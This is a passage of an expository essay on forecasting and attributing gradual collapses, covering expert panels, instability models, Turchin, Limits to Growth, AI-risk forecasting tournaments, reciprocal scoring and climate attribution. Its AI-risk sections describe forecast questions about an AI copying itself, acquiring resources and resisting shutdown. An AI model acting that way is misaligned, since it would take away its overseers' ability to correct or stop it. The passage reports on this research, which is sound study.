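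Expertise gave no advantage on borders, and the small difference in the table could easily be chance. Forecasts about borders also got worse faster than those about nuclear weapons as the deadline moved further away. The average Brier score rose by 0.005 for each extra year on borders and by 0.002 on nuclear weapons. One explanation that Tetlock and colleagues consider is that scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than what makes a region secede.

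The study is small. The five "yes" answers on nuclear weapons come from India, which counts once, and Pakistan and North Korea, which each count twice, once for each round of forecasts. The significance tests treat 126 combinations of question and period as separate observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The scale was also too coarse for rare events. Forecasters who thought something had a 3 per cent chance had to choose between 0 and 10 per cent, and 65 per cent of all answers were zero.

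A single nuclear war could also have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 per cent on average, and the non-experts put it at 13 per cent. No war occurred, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out in that decade, the experts' average score on the 10- and 25-year war questions would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73.

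The study's main limitation as evidence about gradual catastrophes is that its slow variables still changed through datable events. A nuclear programme may take decades, but the question about Pakistan's was settled when the country tested its bombs in 1998. The study is therefore good evidence that experts can sometimes judge whether a slow build-up will end in a particular event, but it doesn't show that anyone can forecast a decline that never produces such an event.

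### Lakatosian scorecards

Tetlock and colleagues describe their study as a contest between radical sceptics, who think long-range political forecasting is futile, and moderate "meliorists", who expect it to work on some topics. Either side can interpret the results in its favour. Sceptics can argue that the nuclear questions were easy, and meliorists that the border experts had to rush, since forecasters spent only about a minute on each country.

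To prevent this, Tetlock and colleagues want the two sides to design the next study together and stake their reputations on the result. Each side would say beforehand how large an advantage it expects experts to have and how far various results would change its mind. The advantage is the average gap between the experts' scores and the comparison group's, divided by how much that gap varies from question to question. In the proposal's example, the sceptics expect an advantage of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the meliorists expect 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

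The experts' advantage was 0.40 on nuclear weapons and about −0.08 on borders. If both bets are bell curves and the 126 nuclear scores are independent, the nuclear result is about 30 times as probable under the meliorists' bet as under the sceptics'. The border result is about four times as probable under the sceptics' bet as under the meliorists'. Tetlock and colleagues wrote both bets after seeing the data, so these aren't real bets, but they show how much a single study could settle if both sides committed to their predictions in advance.

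Reviewers would then fill in what Tetlock and colleagues call a Lakatosian scorecard, after the philosopher who distinguished progressive research programmes from degenerating ones. It rates each side on "threat deflection", how forcefully it dismisses unwelcome findings, and "generativity", how actively it looks for new predictions that could fail. Sceptics would score high on deflection if they went on calling the nuclear questions easy, because the experts' lead persisted when Tetlock and colleagues looked only at the hard cases. They would score high on generativity if they helped to write harder questions. The worst grade goes to a side that backs out of its bet without giving a testable reason.

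Tetlock and colleagues accept that such marks are partly subjective, since reviewers can disagree about whether something is a new discovery or a fishing expedition. The scorecard also grades how people argue, and people who argue badly may still be right. But it is useful for slow declines because reviewers can apply it every few years, long before anyone knows whether the catastrophe has happened.

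### Eighteen hits and 233 false alarms

Statistical models can cover far more countries than a panel of experts. The best-known model of political breakdown comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes how the model forecasts civil wars, sudden losses of democracy and similar crises two years ahead.

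The model uses only four facts about a country: its type of regime, its infant mortality relative to the world average, whether at least four of its neighbours have armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates severely against a minority. Regime type matters most. The odds of instability were over 30 times as high in partial democracies where rival blocs treat politics as winner-takes-all as in full autocracies.

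Goldstone and colleagues developed the model by comparing 117 outbreaks of instability with 351 stable cases from the same regions and years. It classified about 80 per cent of each group correctly. But outbreaks made up a quarter of this sample, whereas instability breaks out in only about 2 per cent of countries in a given year. The researchers therefore also ranked every eligible country for each year from 1995 to 2004, using coefficients estimated only from earlier data.

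| Risk ranking two years before | Instability broke out | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 18 | 233 |
| Everyone else | 3 | 992 |

The model warned of 18 of the 21 outbreaks, but 93 per cent of its warnings were false alarms. Predicting stability everywhere would have been right 98 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the model, but would have missed every outbreak. The percentage of correct answers is therefore a poor measure of skill at forecasting rare events. A better measure compares how common instability was in the top fifth by predicted risk and in the rest. It was 24 times as common in the top fifth. Even so, the risk there was only 7 per cent a year, which could justify sending more diplomats to a country but would hardly justify evacuating it.

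The Brier score can also hide this kind of skill. A forecaster who gave 7.2 per cent to every country in the top fifth and 0.3 per cent to the others would have scored 0.0158 on these cases, compared with 0.0166 for one who gave every country the overall average of 1.7 per cent. Telling apart groups whose risks differ by a factor of 24 improves the score by only about 5 per cent, because nearly all the cases are uneventful and both forecasters do well on them.

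The test was on past data, and Goldstone and colleagues had already used many of the decade's outbreaks when they chose their four variables. Only four of the 21 outbreaks were new to them, and the model put three of those in the top fifth.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's predictive power varied a lot over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the decade that Goldstone and colleagues had used to test the model, which has performed relatively poorly since. The Arab uprisings of 2011 may explain some of this drop, because they broke out in autocracies, which the model rates as fairly safe, but they don't explain all of it. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems with models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. This makes a slow decline harder to forecast,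 because the forecast has to rely on the same relationships for decades.

The model also misses slow declines by definition. A loss of democracy normally counts only if a country drops at least six points within three years on a 21-point scale. A country that lost one point a year could go from full democracy to full dictatorship in 20 years without meeting that threshold.

Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019), researchers connected with V-Dem, used a more sensitive target. In *Varieties of Forecasts*, they estimated the risk that a country would drop at least one step within two years on a four-step scale from liberal democracy to closed autocracy. This target can capture a gradual slide, but only when the country crosses a line between categories. It also depends on V-Dem's expert ratings, so any drift in the experts' standards would affect it too.

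The rarity of the events is still a problem for such models too. Suppose that 4 per cent of countries drop a step in a two-year period, and that a model catches 80 per cent of these drops but raises false alarms for 20 per cent of the other countries. Only one in seven of its warnings would be correct. Forecasts also still cover only short periods. ViEWS, a leading system for forecasting armed conflict, looks up to three years ahead, while Orbán spent 16 years in power.

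### Turchin's forecast of a turbulent decade

Goldstone had earlier proposed a theory about pressures that build up over decades. The complexity scientist Peter Turchin developed this "structural-demographic theory". In early 2010, he used it in a letter to *Nature* to predict growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next ten years. When protests and riots spread across America in 2020, several magazines presented Turchin as the scientist who had predicted them.

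Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, explain that the theory treats revolutions like earthquakes. Nobody can predict the trigger, but it may be possible to measure the pressure. Their measure is a product of three factors:

political stress = popular distress × competition among elites × weakness of the state

Popular distress rises when wages fall behind GDP per person, and when more people live in cities or are in their twenties. Competition rises when would-be members of the elite outnumber the good positions for them. The weakness of the state is its debt as a share of GDP multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. Stress is the product of these three factors, so it doubles if each rises by 26 per cent.

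Turchin's letter named the places, the period and the direction of change, but it didn't fix an indicator or a threshold. It also didn't make clear which theory the forecast would test. Davies (2023), in *Peter Turchin’s empty prophecies*, quotes the letter's observation that American instability had spiked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so that another spike could be due around 2020. The Lexington Institute's *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?* likewise treats the letter as being about a 50-year cycle. Turchin and Korotayev say that the forecast came from the stress formula and that the 50-year cycle isn't part of the theory, but Turchin published the details of the American model only in 2013. The blog Overcoming Bias noted that Turchin also saw a longer wave, which pointed to a peak in the decades around 2040; having two cycles gives a forecaster more chances of being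 right.

Turchin and Korotayev assessed the forecast by counting riots and anti-government demonstrations up to 2018. Both became about ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and Britain showed the same pattern. This was a real success, because unrest had been declining for decades and extrapolating that trend would have predicted more calm. The increase also partly rebuts Davies's criticism that Turchin "lucked out" when the pandemic and the murder of George Floyd came in 2020, since it was already visible in the data by 2018.

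The assessment is weaker evidence for the theory behind the forecast. Turchin and Korotayev chose their two indicators after most of the decade had passed. They checked their source against an independent database, but only up to 2010, so the later rise may partly reflect more thorough news coverage. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations in America were five times as common as riots, so much of the increase was people exercising a democratic right.

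Other explanations also fit the data. The financial crisis of 2008 had already hit all these countries when Turchin made the forecast, and smartphones soon made protests easier to organise. Turchin and Korotayev found "remarkably similar" rises in France, Italy and Spain, for which they had no full models. They count this in the theory's favour, but one would also expect a shared shock to cause similar rises in five countries. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to test whether unrest rose most where the stress formula's value had risen most.

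Turchin later made a much more precise prediction. In January 2017, *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s* set two thresholds for the United States: more than 100 deadly events of political violence in five years, and more than five deaths per million people in the same period. The events would come from a database already described in *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010* (Turchin 2012). Turchin wrote that the theory was wrong if violence did not exceed these thresholds by 2025, a clearer commitment than most writers on social decline have made.

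Nine years later, in *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction*, Turchin declared the prediction fulfilled because the latest five-year count had just passed 100 events. He gives no figure for deaths and describes the prediction as if it had concerned only the number of events. The second threshold, five deaths per million people, was much harder to reach. In a country of about 335 million, that is nearly 1,700 deaths, or around 17 per event if there were 100 events. Turchin had warned in 2017 that one large attack could distort the death toll, which is a good reason to give it less weight but not to leave it out.

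Even the first threshold was easier to meet than it looked. A reader commented under the 2017 post that most recent events in the database were rampage shootings, and estimated that these alone occurred about 70 times every five years. Turchin now says that violence by individuals dominates the current peak, but he and Korotayev had described the theory as being about collective violence, such as riots and civil wars. The number of events roughly matched the prediction, but most of the violence was not collective.

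### *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a famous forecast of slow global collapse. It used a computer model, World3, to simulate population, industrial output, food, natural resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. In the "standard run", in which people carry on much as before, growth continues into the twenty-first century. Obtaining scarce resources then takes a growing share of industrial output, and output, food and eventually population fall.

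The book named its variables in advance and drew the path that each would take. But Meadows and colleagues said they were showing general patterns of behaviour, not exact predictions. They left the vertical scales off their graphs and deliberately kept the time axis vague. They also published other runs, some ending in collapse for different reasons and others with no collapse. A critic in 1990 would therefore have struggled to name a figure that contradicted the book.

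*A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) compared these runs with data up to 2000 and found that the data followed the standard run more closely than two more hopeful ones. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared newer data with four scenarios from a 2004 version of the model. The data best fitted a scenario in which resources are twice as plentiful and pollution causes a collapse, and another in which rapid technological progress prevents a steep collapse, although growth still stops. The scenario in which the world deliberately stabilises itself fitted worst.

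Even a close fit in these comparisons is only weak evidence of a coming collapse, though the comparisons are often reported as confirmation of one. They mostly test the forecast of growth, which nobody disputed. Nearly all the scenarios show growth until about 2020, as would a model with no limits in it. Of Herrington's two best-fitting scenarios, one ends in collapse and the other doesn't.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model's parameters to fit recent data. The recalibrated model still produced a collapse, with most of the peaks somewhat later than before. Updating a model is reasonable, but if every update postpones the peak, the work will start to look like what Lakatos called a degenerating research programme. The recalibrated model predicts that industrial output will start to fall soon, so the next two decades will test it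 far better than the past five decades did.

A table in *The Limits to Growth* showed how long resources would last if consumption kept growing. If nobody found more than the known reserves, gold would run out by 1981 and oil by 1992. If reserves were five times as large, gold would last until about 2001 and oil until about 2022. Critics often cite the first pair of dates as the book's predictions and overlook the second, though neither was a forecast.

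### Infant deaths and the end of the Soviet Union

In *La chute finale* ("The Final Fall"), published in 1976, the French demographer Emmanuel Todd argued that the Soviet system was close to breaking point and would crumble or collapse within "ten, twenty or thirty years". One of his main clues was infant mortality. According to official figures, it had risen from 22.9 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 27.9 in 1974, which was extraordinary for an industrial country in peacetime. The government then stopped publishing the figures. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, 15 years after the book appeared.

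Todd's forecast had a deadline of 2006, an outcome that everyone could recognise, and an indicator that the Soviet government had no wish to exaggerate. But the book gave no rule connecting the indicator to the outcome, such as how large a rise in infant deaths signals a collapse, or how often states survive such a rise. Goldstone and colleagues later found that countries with high infant mortality are more prone to instability, but their model compares levels between countries and is little help in interpreting a rise of five deaths per 1,000.

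Infant mortality may also be a poor indicator. Some demographers later argued that part of the increase came from better registration of infant deaths, especially in Central Asia. By 1990 the official rate had fallen back to about 22, roughly where it was before the rise, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that the danger was receding a year before the state collapsed.

Many other explanations fit the Soviet collapse at least as well, including the fall in oil prices in the 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and nationalism in the republics. Rising infant mortality was a sign that something was wrong with Soviet society, but the figures might have been the same if the country had stagnated for another 50 years.

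Others forecast the end of the Soviet Union for different reasons. The dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in the title of a 1970 essay whether it would survive until 1984, and expected a war with China to destroy it. In 1978 the historian Hélène Carrère d'Encausse pointed to the fast-growing Muslim population of Central Asia. The war never happened, and the Central Asian republics were among the last to leave. Both writers became famous for predicting the collapse, although it didn't happen the way either had described.

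### The forecasts that people forget

Turchin and Todd are well known partly because their forecasts came true, which makes it hard to tell how much skill they had. If 20 writers each predict a different upheaval, and each prediction has an independent 20 per cent chance of coming true by luck, the probability that at least one succeeds is 99 per cent, and on average four will. If journalists then interview only the writers who succeeded, readers will probably credit them with skill even though they were lucky.

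According to Davies, Turchin's letter was one of many responses to *Nature*'s question about where various fields would be in ten years. Reporters in 2020 may have picked Turchin because he had predicted that year's turmoil, and they had no reason to check how the other contributors had done. A fair assessment of Todd would likewise include *After the Empire* (2002), which forecast the breakdown of American dominance.

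A forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing a whole set of predictions at once. Tetlock's participants did this, and they didn't choose the questions. Turchin's team is now building models of twelve contemporary countries and plans to publish predictions for the coming decades. If the team names the indicators and thresholds for all twelve beforehand, and the theory predicts calm in some of them, readers will be able to find the failed predictions as easily as the successful ones.

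## How can a forecast be judged before the outcome is known?

Tetlock waited 25 years to score his forecasters, and most people who make a forecast for 2100 will die before it can be scored. Researchers have tried two alternatives to waiting. They look for near-term events that ought to change the long-range forecast, and they score forecasters on how well they predict one another's answers.

### What an indicator question is worth

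Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent probability to the collapse of a country's democracy by 2060. The forecaster also thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the government will take over the election commission by 2030, and that this would raise the probability of collapse to 40 per cent. If the takeover doesn't happen, the probability has to fall to a value *p* that keeps the overall forecast at 20 per cent:

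0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × *p* = 0.2

This gives *p* = 11.4 per cent. A forecaster who is right about a probability *q* can expect a Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.160 for the original forecast. After learning whether the takeover happened, the forecaster can expect

0.3 × (0.4 × 0.6) + 0.7 × (0.114 × 0.886) = 0.143

The indicator question is therefore worth 0.017, about 11 per cent of the value of a complete answer. A question about an event with only a 1 per cent chance of happening would improve the expected score by just 0.005, even if the event raised the probability of collapse to 90 per cent, because the forecaster would almost certainly learn only that it hadn't happened.

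The Forecasting Research Institute used this reasoning to look for early signs that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Interviewees first gave a probability of extinction, then named an event that was at least 10 per cent likely within several years and would raise that probability a lot. Assuming that event had happened, they named another for a later date, and then a third. A diagram of these events is called a conditional tree.

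The institute turned the suggestions into 75 questions with exact resolution criteria. One was whether AI systems will seriously restrict people's lives by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5 per cent of a country's voters from voting in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues calculated the value of each question with a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. This choice makes little difference in the example above (10 per cent instead of 11).

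The best question in the main comparison was worth 6.3 per cent of a complete answer, while the best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites was worth 0.28 per cent. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. But "informative" here refers only to how much eight people expected the answers to change their minds, and they made some of their estimates in a minute or less.

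Earlier, *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a method in which experts list milestones on the way to some major change, draw arrows to show which depend on which, and pick out those that many others depend on. The paper calls these milestones canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air, and one of its examples concerns language models that could undermine democracy. The resulting map doesn't require probabilities, and it shows why experts think a milestone matters, which a probability alone doesn't. But without numbers, it can't show how much a forecast should change when a milestone is reached.

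Language models could suggest indicator questions much more cheaply than interviews can. *CruxBench* (September 2026) tested eight models on 293 questions that had already resolved on the betting site Polymarket. Each model read up to ten news articles about a question and proposed a smaller one that would resolve within a 30-day period. If the answer to the smaller question was informative, the betting price on the main question should have moved when that answer became known. The benchmark measures this movement in bits, and the election commission question above would score 0.07 bits.

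| How the moment was chosen | Average information (bits) |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.007 |
| By the best model's question (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.016 |
| With hindsight, at the largest price movement | 0.129 |

Only three of the eight models clearly beat random timing. Stronger models have appeared since, but a test on past questions can't fairly include models that may have learned the answers in training.

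Small differences in wording could greatly change a question's score. After the theft of jewels from the Louvre in 2025, one model wrote a question about whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another wrote one about whether they would arrest and charge a suspect. The market moved when the police made arrests, so the first question scored 0.135 bits. The second scored only 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, when traders already expected them.

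The benchmark's scoring suits sudden news. It compares the average price on the day before an answer with the average on the day after, so evidence that builds up over several years would barely register. A good indicator of a slow decline could therefore score poorly.

### Two attempts to settle a disagreement about AI

The same institute has twice brought together people who disagree about existential risk. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants and ran from June to October 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median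 superforecaster at 0.38 per cent.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people look harder for evidence that supports their own views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried others were about the long-range risk.

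By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, on subjects including nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The results therefore gave little reason to trust one group's extinction forecasts over the other's, although their forecasts of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. The sample was also small, since it takes about 100 questions to distinguish skilled forecasters from lucky ones, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*.

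Even a clearly better forecast on a near-term question might not do much to settle the disagreement about catastrophe. The superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, so the experts were closer. But a superforecaster could accept that AI is advancing faster than expected and still doubt that it will kill everyone.

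A smaller follow-up in April and May 2023 looked for near-term questions that would reduce the disagreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe pairing 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, with 11 people concerned about AI. The two groups discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

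| Median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Some of the small change in forecasts came from events outside the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

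One of the best near-term questions was whether, by 2030, the AI evaluator METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, leaving about 95 per cent of the disagreement. This estimate rests partly on inference, because participants stated their forecasts only for the case in which the event happened, and the researchers worked out the forecasts for the other case.

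One reason for the small effect is arithmetical. A sceptic at 0.1 per cent can expect at most a one-in-ten chance of ever moving to 1 per cent or higher, because a two-in-ten chance would mean the forecast should already be at least 0.2 per cent. The groups also wanted to know different things. Concerned participants cared most about progress in making AI safe, while sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

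People may also understand the same event differently. A concerned participant who hears that an AI resisted being shut down might picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might assume that it met the question's criteria only on a technicality. *All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting* adds that people often disagree because they see the world differently, and that a list of questions about a single outcome may not reveal those differences.

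Much of the disagreement was about timing, and a question that resolves in 2030 can do little to settle it. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Over the next thousand years, though, the concerned group gave a 40 per cent probability to a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent.

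Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. Relying on peers in this way is reasonable if they would change their minds only because of new evidence, but it could also spread a mistake through the group.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring judges a forecast by comparing it with other people's forecasts. Organisers divide forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. If people expect the other team to research a question carefully and answer it honestly, they can best predict its answer by doing the same.

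Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, acknowledge that people could also agree on a lazy answer. They imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A careless guess is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. If the forecasters win a prize only when all three agree, they win it whether they agree on zero or on 500 million.

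Their remedy is to recruit at least one person who always works hard and make sure the others know it. Hard work then becomes the best choice for everyone, provided everyone expects it to lead to the same answer. That condition may hold for oil prices, but it doesn't hold for every long-range forecast. In the project on AI risk, one group's forecast was still 0.12 per cent after careful work, and the other's was 20 per cent.

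Reciprocal scoring can also discourage dissent. A forecaster who believes that a catastrophe has a 30 per cent probability, but expects the other team's median to be 10 per cent, will get the best score by saying 10. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, forecasters also care about the truth for its own sake. If the prize matters three times as much to this forecaster as the truth does, the best answer is

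(1 × 30 + 3 × 10) / 4 = 15 per cent

Large teams reduce the risk that people will suppress useful information because they think nobody else has it. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team will miss it is only 0.5 per cent (0.9⁵⁰). But a large team doesn't help if everyone has read the same misleading article.

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups, in which prizes were awarded for accuracy, by reciprocal scoring, or by lottery.

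| Prize awarded for | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 |
| Accuracy | −0.53 |

The errors are measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean. Reciprocal scoring worked almost as well as scoring against the outcomes, but did slightly worse when the researchers also considered people's ranges of uncertainty.

This is good evidence that the method can motivate people to do careful work, but the test was easier than a forecast for 2100 would be. The people under reciprocal scoring were trying to match a panel of superforecasters, who were competing for prizes based on real outcomes less than four weeks away. In a contest about 2100, neither team would expect its prize to depend on a real outcome.

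The economist Dražen Prelec proposed another method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. People answer a question and also predict how others will answer it. They earn more for an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = log(actual share / average predicted share)

Suppose 40 per cent of people answer "yes" when asked whether a fishery will collapse. Those who say "yes" predict on average that 35 per cent of people will say "yes", while those who say "no" predict 20 per cent. The geometric mean of everyone's predictions is then about 25 per cent, so each "yes" scores log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and each "no" scores −0.20.

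The method encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. They expect their true opinion to be more common than people predict on average, so they hope to score well by stating it. They are also scored on how accurately they predict the share of people who give each answer, which discourages them from distorting those predictions. Karger and colleagues cite a study in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest. However, the theory assumes that people start from the same background beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since.

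In 2023 Siddarth Srinivasan and colleagues proposed a prediction market that can pay traders without knowing the outcome. Traders state their probabilities one after another, and each can see the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has some chance of closing. The organisers then pay most of the traders according to how well their forecasts match the last one. The last forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because the trader who made it has seen all the others and so has the most information. Traders who expect later traders to be honest do best by being honest too.

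All three methods can reward a mistake that everyone shares. If the commission that overestimated the cod stock in the 1970s had split its scientists into two teams using the same flawed data, the teams would probably have agreed and received high scores under reciprocal scoring. The truth serum could have rewarded them for honestly reporting the overestimate, and the last trader in a self-resolving market would probably have believed it too.

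Adding more forecasters wouldn't help much. Suppose each forecaster's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 20 points, and all the estimates also share an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The averages of two teams of 50 would then differ by about 4 points, but both would typically miss the truth by about 10, so their close agreement would make the forecasts look much more accurate than they were.

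### Testing the link to the final outcome

The outcomes of indicator questions test only part of the forecast. Suppose a second forecaster agrees that the government has a 30 per cent chance of taking over the election commission, but thinks a takeover would not affect whether democracy collapses. If the takeover happens, both forecasters get a Brier score of 0.49 on the indicator question. The first then raises the probability of collapse to 40 per cent, and the second leaves it at 20. Their scores don't show who is right, because nobody has scored their judgments about the link between the takeover and the collapse.

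An indicator question can make a forecast worse if the forecaster is mistaken about how the indicator is linked to the outcome. Suppose the true probability of collapse is 25 per cent after a takeover and 17.9 per cent without one. The first forecaster, who moves to 40 per cent after a takeover and 11.4 per cent without one, will have an expected Brier score of 0.169, which is worse than the 0.160 expected from ignoring the indicator and staying at 20 per cent. The question looked valuable only because the forecaster used the same mistaken link to calculate its value.

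McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, when questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. This would show whether forecasters had described their own reasoning accurately, but not whether that reasoning is sound. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments, including judgments of how informative a question is. This would test a forecaster's view of a question only against other people's opinions, which may share the same error.

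Main questions whose outcomes are known can be used to test whether the smaller questions help. *CruxBench* gave three other language models the answers to the smaller questions and asked them to forecast the main ones. With the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions, their average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. The answers therefore helped on average, but the events came from a betting site and were within months of each other. The test did not cover links between events in 2030 and a catastrophe in 2100.

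Researchers can also test a link on comparable past cases. If the true rates of collapse are 40 per cent after a takeover and 11.4 per cent without one, they need more than 100 cases to detect the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level with 90 per cent power. There may be that many fisheries or elected governments to study, but there are no past cases of human extinction. Even where there are enough cases, a link that held in the past may since have changed.

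Forecasters of a slow decline can also divide a long causal link into shorter ones. They could predict how a takeover by 2030 would affect press freedom in 2035, and how that would affect the fairness of elections in 2040. Each prediction could then be proved wrong at a known date, and observers in several countries could begin testing it long before 2060. The last step, from unfair elections to a lasting collapse, still could not be tested until later.

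## How can causes be established after a gradual collapse, or after one was averted?

After a collapse, everyone can see the outcome, but people may still disagree about what caused it. To show that something contributed, they have to compare the actual world with a world without that cause, which nobody can observe. Climate scientists have the best-developed method for making this comparison, which they use to study extreme weather.

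They estimate the probability of an event such as a heatwave in today's climate, *p*₁, and in a climate without human-caused warming, *p*₀. The fraction of attributable risk is

FAR = 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁

If warming raises the yearly probability of a heatwave from 0.02 to 0.08, the fraction of the risk attributable to warming is 1 − 0.02/0.08 = 0.75. Over a thousand years, we would expect 80 such heatwaves with warming and 20 without it, so three-quarters of the 80 are extra. *DADA* (2015) quotes an early result of this kind, from 2004, that human influence very likely accounted for over half the risk of a European summer more than 1.6°C warmer than normal.

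In January 2026, temperatures in Melbourne and Sydney rose above 40°C. World Weather Attribution's *Climate change eclipses La Niña cooling in Australia to drive extreme heatwave* (2026) estimates that south-eastern Australia now gets three days of such heat about once every five years. Warming had made the heatwave about 1.6°C hotter and five times as likely, which gives an attributable fraction of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The researchers think a factor of five is probably too low, because climate models show a smaller change than the observations do.

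La Niña, a natural cooling pattern in the Pacific, made the heat 20 to 45 per cent less likely. The formula gives a negative number for a cause that lowers a risk, in this case between −0.25 and −0.82. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) uses the same measure, partly because it covers both causes that raise a risk and causes that lower it.

The result also depends on the baseline. World Weather Attribution found that the heat in Europe in June 2026 was 200 times as likely as it would have been 20 years earlier, according to Fortune (2026), which makes the fraction 0.995 relative to the climate of 2006. It also found that such heat would have been virtually impossible 50 years earlier. Such studies don't always find that warming made an event worse. *Heatwaves were the deadliest climate disasters in 2025, hitting poorest hardest* (Down To Earth,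 2025) reports that warming had made 17 of the 22 events the group examined in depth that year more severe or more likely.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

A fraction of 0.75 can be read as a 75 per cent probability that a particular heatwave would not have happened without warming, but only under two assumptions. Hannart and Naveau (2017) explain in *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* that no third factor can influence both the cause and the event, and that the cause must never prevent the event. If warming prevents some heatwaves while causing others, 0.75 is only the minimum probability.

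Hannart and Naveau call this the probability of necessary causation. They distinguish it from the probability of sufficient causation, which is the chance that adding the cause would produce the event where it would otherwise not have happened:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀) = 1 − 0.92/0.98 = 0.06

Warming was therefore probably necessary for this heatwave but far from sufficient. A judge assigning responsibility for past harm usually needs the probability that a cause was necessary, while a policymaker trying to prevent future harm has more use for the probability that it is sufficient. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) describes a 2004 case about silicone breast implants in which a federal court in California required evidence that the implants had at least doubled the risk of disease. Doubling the risk gives a fraction of 0.5, which means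 the cause was as likely as not to have been necessary.

A slow change can be easier to attribute than a sudden one. To ask whether carbon dioxide emissions caused global warming, Hannart and Naveau define warming as a temperature trend above some threshold. If the threshold is zero, natural variation often exceeds it, so emissions don't look necessary. If the threshold is the observed trend, even a world with emissions often falls short of it, so emissions don't look sufficient. They therefore use the threshold in between that gives the highest probability that emissions were both necessary and sufficient, which is 0.95. The same procedure gives only 0.35 for a heatwave in Argentina in December 2013. The warming trend stands out from natural variation much more clearly than a few hot days do, though a sceptic could object to choosing the threshold that gives the strongest result.

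Most gradual collapses are hard to explain because nobody can simulate them. Climate scientists can run a model many times with and without emissions, but no model of society is good enough to show how often a democracy would have survived without a particular leader. Gradual collapses also tend to have several causes that affect one another.

### Dividing the blame

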